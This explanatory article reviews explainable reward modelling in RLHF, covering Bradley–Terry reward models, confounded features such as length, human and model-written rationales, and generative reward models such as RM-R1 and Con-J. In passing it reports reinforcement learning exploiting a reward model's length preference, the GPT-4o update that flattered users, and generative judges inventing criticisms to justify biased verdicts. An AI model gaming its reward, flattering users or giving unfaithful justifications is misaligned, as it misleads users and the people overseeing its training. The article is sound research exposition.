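# Explainable reward modelling: whether reasons for preferences can separate quality from bias

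## What a pairwise label leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of the models' answers. A developer pays or asks people, called annotators, to pick which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

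A pairwise label records which of two responses an annotator preferred, but not why. Explainable reward modelling is a loose family of proposals for adding the reasons, in the hope that they will help a reward model separate the quality of a response from features that merely please annotators or happen to occur alongside quality. How much reasons could add depends on how much the labels determine by themselves.

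### From choices to a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first take a model that continues web text and train it on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of extending them. Next they collect comparisons and train the reward model on them. Finally they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

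Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives a typical comparison between two responses to a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. They may have chosen it for its accuracy, its confident tone or its technical term, but the dataset keeps only the prompt, the two responses and the choice.

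The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Such a model is a scalar reward model. To learn from choices it needs a rule that connects scores to preferences, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

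The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, which depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

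Training then lowers the average of a loss over all the labels, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is two points higher than the rejected response's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response's reward is two points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

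In the last step the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this step, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from it. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for the annotators, and hard optimisation against a stand-in turns up responses that score well without being good. The annotators' choices reach the language model only through the reward model. If the reward model has latched on to the wrong explanation of those choices, the language model will train towards the wrong explanation. (Direct preference optimisation,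 a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and rewards, so it inherits the difficulty.)

### Correct and longer

Suppose that a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its correctness and its length, with weights $w_c$ and $w_l$. Suppose also that every training pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, and that the correct answer is always exactly one unit longer. The difference in reward is then $w_c + w_l$ for every pair. If annotators pick the correct answer 88 percent of the time, the loss is lowest when $w_c + w_l = 2$, but the data do not determine how that total is split between the two weights. The table gives the probability that three equally good fits assign to the correct answer, first on pairs like those in training and then on a pair where the correct answer is one unit shorter.

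| $w_c$ | $w_l$ | Correct answer longer | Correct answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A million more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum of the two weights more precise. Testing the model on held-out labels from the same dataset would not help either, since the three fits make identical predictions there. Which fit training produces depends on incidental details of the procedure. The loss has the same slope in both weights, so ordinary gradient descent starting from zero raises them equally and ends at (1,1). In that model, one unit of padding adds as much reward as getting the answer right, and padding is usually easier. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that, where the Bradley–Terry form holds, minimising the loss recovers the true preference probabilities for the comparisons in the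 data. The guarantee does not extend to other comparisons.

An obvious remedy is to collect the missing pairs. If annotators compare short correct answers with long wrong ones and split evenly, then $w_c - w_l = 0$, which together with the sum gives (1,1) as the only solution, without anyone having to state a reason. This is a serious alternative to explanations, but it has two limits. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so somebody has to guess which feature to vary. The result also describes how annotators weigh length, not how they should.

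A true reason can replace the missing pairs. Suppose annotators write "because it is correct", and training uses that statement to require that correctness alone account for the preference. The weight on length then falls to zero, and the fitted weights become (2,0).

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated almost exactly this situation with a robot arm. The arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in the training data for that task the larger cube was always red. A reward model trained on labels alone correctly predicted 98 percent of new preferences when the colours stayed the same and 54 percent when they were swapped. The team then added to each label the reason that the cube is larger. Their method turns this reason into a direction in the model's representation of the robot's movements. It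 requires the difference in reward along that direction to explain the preference, and penalises differences in reward along other directions. Accuracy with swapped colours rose to 82 percent.

The reasons do not account for all of that rise. The better model had also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, and labels alone on both tasks already gave 60 percent. A simpler method that used the reason only as an extra thing to predict gave 62. When the team removed the penalty from their own method, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87 to 73 percent. So the reasons helped mostly by ruling out other features, and merely having them in the data helped little. The gap was wider when the models worked from camera images. Labels alone gave 17 percent, far below chance, as one would expect of a model that had learnt colour, and reasons gave 71.

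Every reason in these experiments was true, because a program generated it from the known rule. Hwang and colleagues list reliable reasons among their method's assumptions, and the two-weight example shows what can happen when reasons are false. If annotators choose by length, with true weights (0,2), but write "because it is correct", training on the reasons gives (2,0). On the pair with the short correct answer, this model favours the correct answer with a probability of 0.88, whereas the annotators would have picked it with a probability of 0.12. The reward model is a better judge than the annotators, but it misrepresents how they chose, and anyone who reads the reasons will conclude that length played no part. If annotators instead choose by correctness but write "more thorough", a phrase that tracks length, training gives (0,2), which is worse than the (1,1) that the labels alone would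 have produced.

A rationale, the text that gives the reasons for a preference, is *faithful* if it names what actually led to the judgment. Both false reasons were unfaithful, but the first helped and the second did harm.

### Other gaps in the record

Confounded features are not the only problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the fact that annotators have little time and check what is cheap to check, such as fluency, length and format. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

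$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would find after full deliberation, $\beta$ (not the penalty strength above) measures how much of that difference affects the choice when attention is limited, and $\eta$ is a default tendency unconnected with value, such as a habit of picking the first response. We can infer only $\ell$ from the choices. An even split between two responses may mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few annotators noticed. Xing proves that for any values assigned to the responses, some set of default tendencies reproduces the observed choices exactly. So neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind can recover the values.

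Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The majority chooses correctly in every comparison, but its size depends on how visible the difference is: 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent A over C, and 88 percent B over C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous chatbots, for this kind of inconsistency and found more than sampling noise would produce (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, though, and pooling different users and prompts could also have caused it.

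Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the pooling of different people's preferences in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but never reaches the reward model. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, and the students who need it lose most. Each label is accurate but doesn't record who made it or why. They also prove that standard training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count, whether or not anyone would have chosen that rule for combining people's preferences.

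A stated reason could in principle fill either gap. If a rater marks a tie and writes "I could not tell whether the code runs", we know the responses may still differ in quality. If a rater writes "I do not qualify for this grant", we learn a personal circumstance that affected the choice but is missing from the label.

### Quality and bias, provisionally

For now, quality means whatever the people responsible for the training would want annotators to count, given full information and time to reflect. Bias is any influence on a preference from a feature that should not count. Both definitions depend on someone's judgment about what should count, and people can disagree about what makes a feature a bias.

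Lambert lists three familiar biases among the problems with preference data: annotators favour wordy responses, certain kinds of formatting, and responses that agree with what the user already believes, even when those responses are less truthful (sycophancy). Experiments with controlled changes to responses have found such biases in trained reward models too. Preferring a response that has one of these features is not always a bias. It is a bias to prefer length for its own sake, but not to prefer a longer answer to a legal question because it covers an important exception.

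A bias that annotators share and apply consistently cannot be detected from how well a reward model fits their labels. Xing shows that a consistent preference for a familiar format is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, and that the fitted score is then the sum of value and that preference.

Bias can also enter a judgment at two points. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models as judges, separates perception (how a judge compares two responses on each attribute) from prioritisation (how much each attribute counts towards the verdict). One judge may wrongly rate the longer answer as more accurate, while another may rate the two as equally accurate but still prefer the longer one. Both judges produce the same label, but their biases need different corrections.

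### Where the reasons can come from

The most direct source of reasons for a preference is the annotator, who can write a sentence or mark the passages that mattered. The annotator made the judgment but may not fully understand what led to it. Written feedback carries more information than a bare choice but is harder to collect, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that developers seldom use it extensively.

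A generative reward model can also supply reasons, because it writes about the two responses before it gives a verdict. Unlike a bare number, this text gives readers reasons they can inspect, but those reasons may not have produced the verdict. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that such models often make up criticisms to justify a biased judgment.

Developers can also fix the reasons before judging begins by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues for this because reducing varied preferences to one number can hide which criterion drove a judgment. Its design compares responses criterion by criterion and combines the results outside the judge, where people can see and edit them. A rubric that lists correctness but not length would settle the two-weight example by fixing in advance that length doesn't count. But a rubric only sets out what should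 influence a judgment, so it gives no information about what influenced the annotators.

The remaining source of reasons is inference. Given many choices and a description of each response, an analyst can estimate which features predict the choices and read the estimated weights as reasons, without anyone having to introspect. But this approach runs into the problem of the two weights, because the estimates cannot separate the effects of features that always vary together in the choices.

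### Three claims that need different evidence

People who recommend adding reasons may be making any of three claims. The first is that explanations improve training, so that the reward model predicts preferences more accurately or the language model that learns from it performs better. The second is that explanations make the judge less biased. The third is that explanations reveal biases that can't be seen in the labels.

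In the two-weight example, all three fits have the same accuracy on held-back labels, which is the usual measure of better training. A less biased judge would differ only on the pair with the short correct answer, where the figure would move from 0.50 towards 0.88. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about bias, and this is true beyond toy examples. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports reward models, trained on 52,326 comparisons in simulated control tasks, that predicted held-back preferences about as well as the training ones. Policies trained on these learned rewards did very badly when measured by the true reward, yet the learned rewards consistently ranked them above policies trained on the true reward. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from later work on language models.

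Detecting bias is also separate from training a less biased reward model. An annotator who admits "I liked the longer one" has revealed a bias, even if the reward model then learns it. The annotators who chose by length wrote "because it is correct", which hid their bias, yet training on those reasons produced a less biased judge. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is unusual in pursuing faithful explanation, bias detection and a better reward model together. It trains a separate model to explain a reward model's scores, favours explanations that the reward model's observed behaviour supports, and then uses them to build new training pairs that counter the biases they reveal.

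## Asking annotators why they prefer a response

A sentence from an annotator can carry much more information than a choice between two responses. The choice carries at most one bit, and only about half a bit on average if the reward model can already predict it 88 percent of the time. Asking how strongly the annotator prefers a response raises the maximum to 2.6 bits on a six-grade scale, but the grade may not show why the annotator prefers it. In the two-weight example, annotators would strongly prefer responses that are both more correct and longer, so the grades could not separate the two features as a true reason can.

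Having to give a reason may also improve an annotator's choice, because the annotator has to look for specific flaws. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research in which people who explained their answers understood a problem better than people who did not.

Other people can also check a reason. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a justification from its annotator guidelines for a prompt that asked for a list with lower-case item markers. The reasons given are that the rejected response used capitals and got facts about respiration wrong. Anyone can check both points against the response, which they couldn't do if the annotator had written only "Response 1".

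### What the HelpSteer annotators wrote

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference was, as far as its creators know, the first open general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They first rated each response from one to five for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they picked the better response, with no option to call a tie, graded how much better it was, and explained the choice in their own words. The dataset has 24,698 usable justifications, which average about four sentences.

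Annotators still often disagreed when they wrote reasons for their preferences. Their raw preferences had an agreement score of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.878 only after the team kept the three closest judgments for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Every annotator wrote reasons, so the results don't show whether doing so improved agreement.

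*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 40,476 pairs, including science, programming and 13 languages other than English, with more than 6,400 annotators. The researchers asked for shorter and more uniform justifications of one or two sentences, opening with a set formula such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". They ruled out vague statements and first-person ones such as "I think that". These rules make the text easier to process, but they also turn it from a report of what the annotator noticed into a claim about the responses, and they exclude admissions such as "I liked the longer one".

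The guidelines also specify which reasons should count, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length should usually not directly affect the ranking, but annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two responses that seem tied. Annotators therefore knew which explanations would be welcome, whatever actually led to their choices.

The team counted how many justifications contained words associated with each of the five attributes. In HelpSteer3, 49.4 percent mentioned correctness, 49.5 percent coherence, 31.2 percent verbosity, 16.5 percent helpfulness and 9.2 percent complexity. Annotators mentioned correctness more often in science (62.4 percent) and verbosity more often in programming (38.0 percent), where they had instructions to check that code had enough comments.

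These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. The two papers use the same list of keywords but report very different figures for HelpSteer2. The earlier paper also used a language model to identify the attributes each justification discussed, which produced a third set of figures.

| Share of HelpSteer2 justifications that mention | Keywords, HelpSteer2 paper | Language model, HelpSteer2 paper | Keywords, HelpSteer3 paper |
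|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |

The papers may have counted slightly different subsets, but that could hardly produce a tenfold difference for verbosity. The order of the attributes also varies between columns, with verbosity ahead of coherence in the first and behind it in the other two.

### What a mention of length can reveal

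Even if the figure of 31.2 percent is right, it is weak evidence of length bias, because the keywords for verbosity include "concise", "brief" and "succinct" along with "comprehensive", "detailed" and "thorough". Annotators who prefer short responses therefore add as much to the total as those who prefer long ones. Remarks about length also fall into other categories. "Redundant", "repetitive" and "unnecessary" count as coherence, while "complete", "informative" and "missing" count as correctness, and a longer response has more chances to be complete.

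Knowing the direction would not show whether a preference is a bias. Another example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines compares two correct answers about photosynthesis, one more than twice as long as the other. The sample justification for preferring the longer one cites its style, formatting and additional facts. That may be a sound reason, since the prompt asked for an explanation and the extra facts are relevant. But the justification doesn't show whether an answer with the same facts in half the space would have been as good, and we would need to know that to call the preference a bias.

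Preferred responses in HelpSteer3 tend to be longer than rejected ones. The average difference is 8.7 to 19.4 percent in the three English subsets and 3.6 percent in the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English data and one on the multilingual data, then tested both on responses with planted errors, in short and long versions. The English model picked the correct response 84.6 percent of the time when both were short, but 59.8 percent when the wrong one was long. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7 to 78.3 percent.

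They next trained the same chatbot against each reward model. On one set of test prompts, its responses had averaged 1,828 characters before this training. The average rose to 6,920 with the English reward model but was 1,830 with the multilingual one. The team suspects that reinforcement learning exploited a mild preference for length in the data and made responses far longer than any the reward model was trained on. They also suggest that many annotators were beginners in the topics they judged and had good reason to like fuller answers. The chatbot with the long responses scored highest on all three of the paper's quality benchmarks, though language models did the scoring.

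The keyword counts show none of this. Justifications in the multilingual subset mention verbosity least often, at 21.7 percent, but they are also much shorter and mention every attribute less often, so the low figure may not reflect the subset's weaker lean towards length. The team found the lean by measuring the responses and testing the reward models on pairs that differed in length.

It is also hard to interpret what annotators leave out of their reasons. A language model searched the HelpSteer2 justifications for other influences and found style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness, in 5.9 percent and agreement with the user's views in 1.4 percent. Earlier research, however, had found that such features substantially affect human judgments. Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. It is equally possible that the guidelines taught annotators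 which reasons to write down. People can also be sincerely mistaken about why they prefer a response.

The justifications would reveal more if someone checked them individually. If an annotator calls a response "more complete", a second annotator could be asked to name what the other response lacks. If they can't name anything, length or polish becomes a more likely explanation for the preference. The published analyses count words instead. Training on the justifications has not improved results so far either. A reward model trained to write them before its verdict scored 88.1 on the RewardBench test, while one trained on the choices alone scored 90.0.

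### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In at least one prominent case, people's comments revealed a problem that numerical measures did not. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

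The standard evaluations before release had looked good, and users seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else. But some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and A/B tests and released the update, but later called this the wrong decision.

The testers noticed something wrong that approval ratings were unlikely to detect, since people tend to approve of flattery. But by OpenAI's account, they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks also included no sycophancy test that could have measured the problem. The episode therefore only weakly supports the claim that reasons can reveal biases that ratings hide, because the testers' remarks gave OpenAI grounds to investigate but it did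 not do so before release.

### Rationales that a model writes for someone else's choice

Written reasons from people are expensive, so Just and colleagues had language models write them. Their method starts from an existing dataset of pairwise labels. For each pair, they show a language model the prompt, both responses and the label, and ask it to explain why the preferred response is better. They then train a chatbot on the labels and the explanations together. The loss extends direct preference optimisation:

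$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big) + \gamma \log \pi\big(e \mid x,\, y^+ \succ y^-\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the familiar Bradley–Terry loss. The reward $\hat r$ is now implicit, and measures how much more likely the chatbot $\pi$ is to write a response than the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started from. The second term rewards the chatbot for assigning a high probability to the explanation $e$, given the prompt and the preference, and $\gamma$ sets its weight (2 in the main experiments). Unlike Hwang and colleagues' method for the robot arm, this loss does not require the stated reason to account for the difference in reward. The explanation is an extra thing to predict, and it affects the chatbot's responses only because the same network produces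 both.

Training with rationales still produced large gains. The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that also wrote the rationales, and up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. On Orca, ordinary training needed 9,000 pairs to level off at a win rate of about 60 percent against a model without preference training. Training with rationales reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually exceeded 66 percent. In direct comparisons on both datasets, the model trained with rationales beat the one trained without them more than 60 percent of the time once it had enough data.

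The content of the rationales mattered. When the team shuffled them so that each was attached to the wrong pair, the resulting chatbot won less than 1 percent of comparisons with one trained on the originals. A chatbot trained on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite won 10 percent.

Length bias seemed to shrink too. On Orca, the average response fell from 2,021 characters with ordinary training to 364 with rationales, and on UltraFeedback from 2,066 to 1,299. Accuracy on trivia questions was slightly higher with rationales, by 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. However, GPT-4o judged the main comparisons and was told to pick the response that was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", which favours shorter responses. That can't fully explain the results, because rationales also raised scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a version that corrects for length.

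The source of the preference for shorter responses is less clear. In the UltraFeedback data, the preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones (1,305 characters against 1,124), yet training with rationales gave much shorter responses than training without them. Just and colleagues observe that responses get shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. The model that wrote the rationales may therefore have added its own criteria for a good answer, in which case the rationales would be useful for training but not faithful to the reasons behind the preferences.

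One of the published examples suggests that this happens. The team had the model write a general and a detailed rationale for each pair of responses. One pair answered a question about which organs secrete hormones. According to the general rationale, the preferred response answers directly while the other goes into excessive detail. According to the detailed rationale, the preferred response explains the hormones in detail while the other doesn't specify them. The rationales can't both be right about the two responses, or about why anyone preferred one of them. Even so, chatbots trained on either kind of rationale beat one trained without rationales.

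The paper's mathematical argument does not close this gap. It defines the value of a rationale as the information the rationale adds about the preference, given the prompt and the responses. That value is highest when the rationale always identifies the preferred response, but the label already supplies this information. The accompanying error bound applies to a model that reads a rationale to predict a preference, whereas the method trains a model to write a rationale for a preference it is given.

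These experiments are good evidence that explanations can improve training and some evidence that they can reduce length bias. They do not test whether people's reasons would do the same. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made even the original judgments, so no person stated a preference or a reason. A model that must justify a given label has no access to what led the annotator to choose it, so its rationale can reveal the annotator's bias only by chance.

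### Letting people correct the inference

A person can also respond to a proposed reason instead of writing one. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system that guesses from each choice what the person cares about, shows the guess in plain language and lets the person correct it. They address a larger version of the two-weight problem. Their preference model represents each option as 4,096 numbers from a language encoder, and twenty choices are too few to determine a weight for each number.

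The first part of the method reduces those numbers to a few meaningful dimensions, in five steps:

1. The system samples pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each side of every pair.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and turns the main ones into named dimensions, each with a description of its two ends. For moral dilemmas, one runs from "public" to "private".
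4. For each dimension, the model judges which option in a pair ranks higher, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgments into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the encoder's 4,096-dimensional space that best predicts the scores.

The system first involves people when it fits a preference model to one person's choices, using only the ten or so dimensions it has found. After each choice, it shows the person the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and states what the choice suggests about each, for example that the person likes emotional depth in films. In one version, the person keeps or removes each statement. In the other, they can move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

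The system averages these responses into a provisional weight for each dimension, $\bar\theta$, and then chooses the final weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{t} \log \sigma\big(s_t\, u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the difference between the two options in choice $t$ along the named dimensions, and $s_t$ is 1 or −1 depending on which option the person chose. The first term fits the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. Since $\mu$ is finite, stated reasons affect the estimate but do not override the choices.

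Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made twenty choices and was randomly assigned to do only that, to also keep or remove statements, or to also move statements along the scale. The table gives the change in the model's accuracy at predicting choices it had not seen, in percentage points.

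| Addition | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing statements | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Moving statements along a scale | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The larger gain came from the dimensions, which rest on reasons that a language model wrote before anyone made a choice. Random directions are an easy baseline, but the team also tried principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which options vary most, without naming them. The named dimensions predicted better than those directions on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, the names therefore make the model readable without much change in accuracy.

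People's corrections had smaller effects. The three standardised gains were small (0.39 and 0.17 on dilemmas, 0.24 on films), and the loss on films could be due to chance. Corrections helped most after only a few choices, and the advantage faded as choices accumulated, as one would expect if corrections mainly supply information that the choices have not yet provided.

Unlike the HelpSteer data, the experiments provide a way to check stated reasons. If someone removes a statement that was true of them, the model should become worse at predicting their other choices. On dilemmas, its predictions improved, so on balance the corrections contained real information about how people choose. On films, keeping or removing statements did not improve prediction, yet participants clearly preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one. People can find an account of their own preferences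 more convincing even when it is no more accurate, so an annotator's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Neither experiment involved bias, since a preference for action films is not an error to correct. The team also ran the first part of the method on chatbot responses, without human participants, and found fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. These dimensions overlapped more than those in other domains. They captured 14 percent of the variation that the best fifteen unnamed directions would capture, compared with 47 to 58 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. An annotator could say directly how much length should matter by correcting the statements about conciseness and depth, but nobody has yet run that experiment with this system.

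## Reward models that give reasons before a verdict

A generative reward model explains its own choices, unlike the language model in Just and colleagues' method, which explains choices somebody else has made. Developers usually train generative reward models on the same pairwise labels as scalar ones, so the annotators still supply no reasons.

One argument for this design is that it makes better use of what the language model has already learned. The layer that produces a scalar reward model's score starts from random values and learns only from the labels. A generative reward model keeps the layer that picks the next word, so it can still write, for example, that a proof has a gap. It can also work through the task before giving a verdict, for example by solving a maths problem and comparing its result with both answers.

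The other argument is that people can check the reasons. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which its generative reward model, Con-J, compares two answers to the question of what the date was 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J chose "July 13" and cited that answer's correct subtraction. The label favours "July 12", and the paper lists Con-J's verdict as an error, but 13 July is the right date. A reader who checks the subtraction cited in the rationale can find the mistake in the label.

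### From short critiques to long reasoning

Early work used critiques to help reward models. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) reported that critiques from larger models helped more, and that a small set written by people did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes later work as pushing towards ever longer rationales, often through reinforcement learning.

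*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that reasons before giving a verdict. The model first classifies the prompt. If the task is maths or code, it solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. If the task is ordinary conversation, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them. In training, the model first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of Claude's original judgments had been wrong, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after seeing the right verdict. The model then went through outcome-only reinforcement learning, which gave it a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't, regardless of its rationale.

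The best version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 across three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best scalar model. One of the three, RM-Bench, pairs right and wrong responses in several styles. In its easy comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones the wrong response does.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 91.8 | 44.8 |
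| Nemotron-4, 340B | Scalar | 92.0 | 81.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Generative | 86.7 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative | 90.9 | 89.5 | 76.7 |

The scalar model that leads on RewardBench does worse than chance when style favours the wrong response. RM-R1's accuracy falls by only 13 points from the easy comparisons to the hard ones.

It is less clear how much of RM-R1's advantage comes from the rationales. Its lead is largest where it can solve the problem itself: it scores 91.8 percent on maths, against 71.4 for the best scalar model. On chat the figures are 74.2 and 71.3, and on safety RM-R1 has no lead. The training data helped too. Chen's team included about 8,500 pairs designed to counter length bias, and removed a large subset in which every rejected response contained a formatting marker that no accepted response had, a shortcut that any reward model could have learnt.

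The most useful comparison is with a model that Chen and colleagues trained on the same data to give only the verdict. It averaged 77.4, against 81.2 for the version of RM-R1 built on the same base model. On RM-Bench, it scored 75.4, compared with 79.1 for RM-R1 and 70.9 for the best scalar model. So reasoning seems to help, but the verdict-only model achieves about half of RM-R1's lead over the best scalar model on that benchmark.

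RM-R1's text can also be persuasive but partly wrong. In a published example, it compares two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, gives accuracy the most weight, and marks one response down for symptoms that are "not typical", including vision loss. But vision loss is a recognised complication, because the disease can damage the retina. RM-R1 also accepts the other response's doubtful claim about dark patches on the hands and feet.

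By late 2026 developers were testing generative reward models on a wider set of benchmarks. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use seven, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. On all seven, a generative model trained on verdicts and some human critiques beat one trained on verdicts alone. They argue that training on verdicts alone is weak because, with only two possible verdicts, a model can easily reach the right one after a bad critique, and training then reinforces the critique too.

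### How Con-J learns from its own judgments

Con-J is older and smaller than RM-R1, but its experiments isolate the effect of rationales better. For *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the version of the work published a year later, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of judge from the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same labels: a scalar reward model, Con-J, and a variant of Con-J that gives only its verdict. They also planted biases in the training data, so they knew which feature the judges should ignore.

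Con-J learns from judgments that the model itself writes, in three steps:

1. The untrained model judges each pair of answers eight times, with some randomness. It then writes two more judgments, one after a hint that the first answer is better and one after a hint that the second is.
2. A program compares the verdicts with the label. It accepts judgments whose verdict matches and rejects those with the opposite verdict or no clear verdict.
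3. The program pairs accepted judgments with rejected ones, and training makes the accepted judgment in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

The hints are used because the model often gives the same verdict all eight times, which leaves nothing to contrast. Without them, accuracy on maths falls from 85.0 to 77.4 percent. But a hinted judgment justifies a verdict the model was told to reach, as in Just and colleagues' method.

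The third step uses direct preference optimisation, applied to judgments instead of chatbot responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(p,j^+) - \hat r(p,j^-)\big) - \alpha \log \pi(j^+ \mid p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt with both answers, $j^+$ is an accepted judgment and $j^-$ is a rejected one. The first term contrasts the two judgments using the same implicit reward $\hat r$ as in Just and colleagues' loss. The last term trains the model to imitate accepted judgments, and its weight $\alpha$ is one millionth. Neither the filter nor the loss checks whether a rationale is true, so "Answer 1 is better because it is longer" passes the filter whenever the label favours Answer 1.

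The table shows the percentage of human preferences that each judge predicted correctly after training on ordinary data.

| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Con-J, verdict only | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J, with rationales | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

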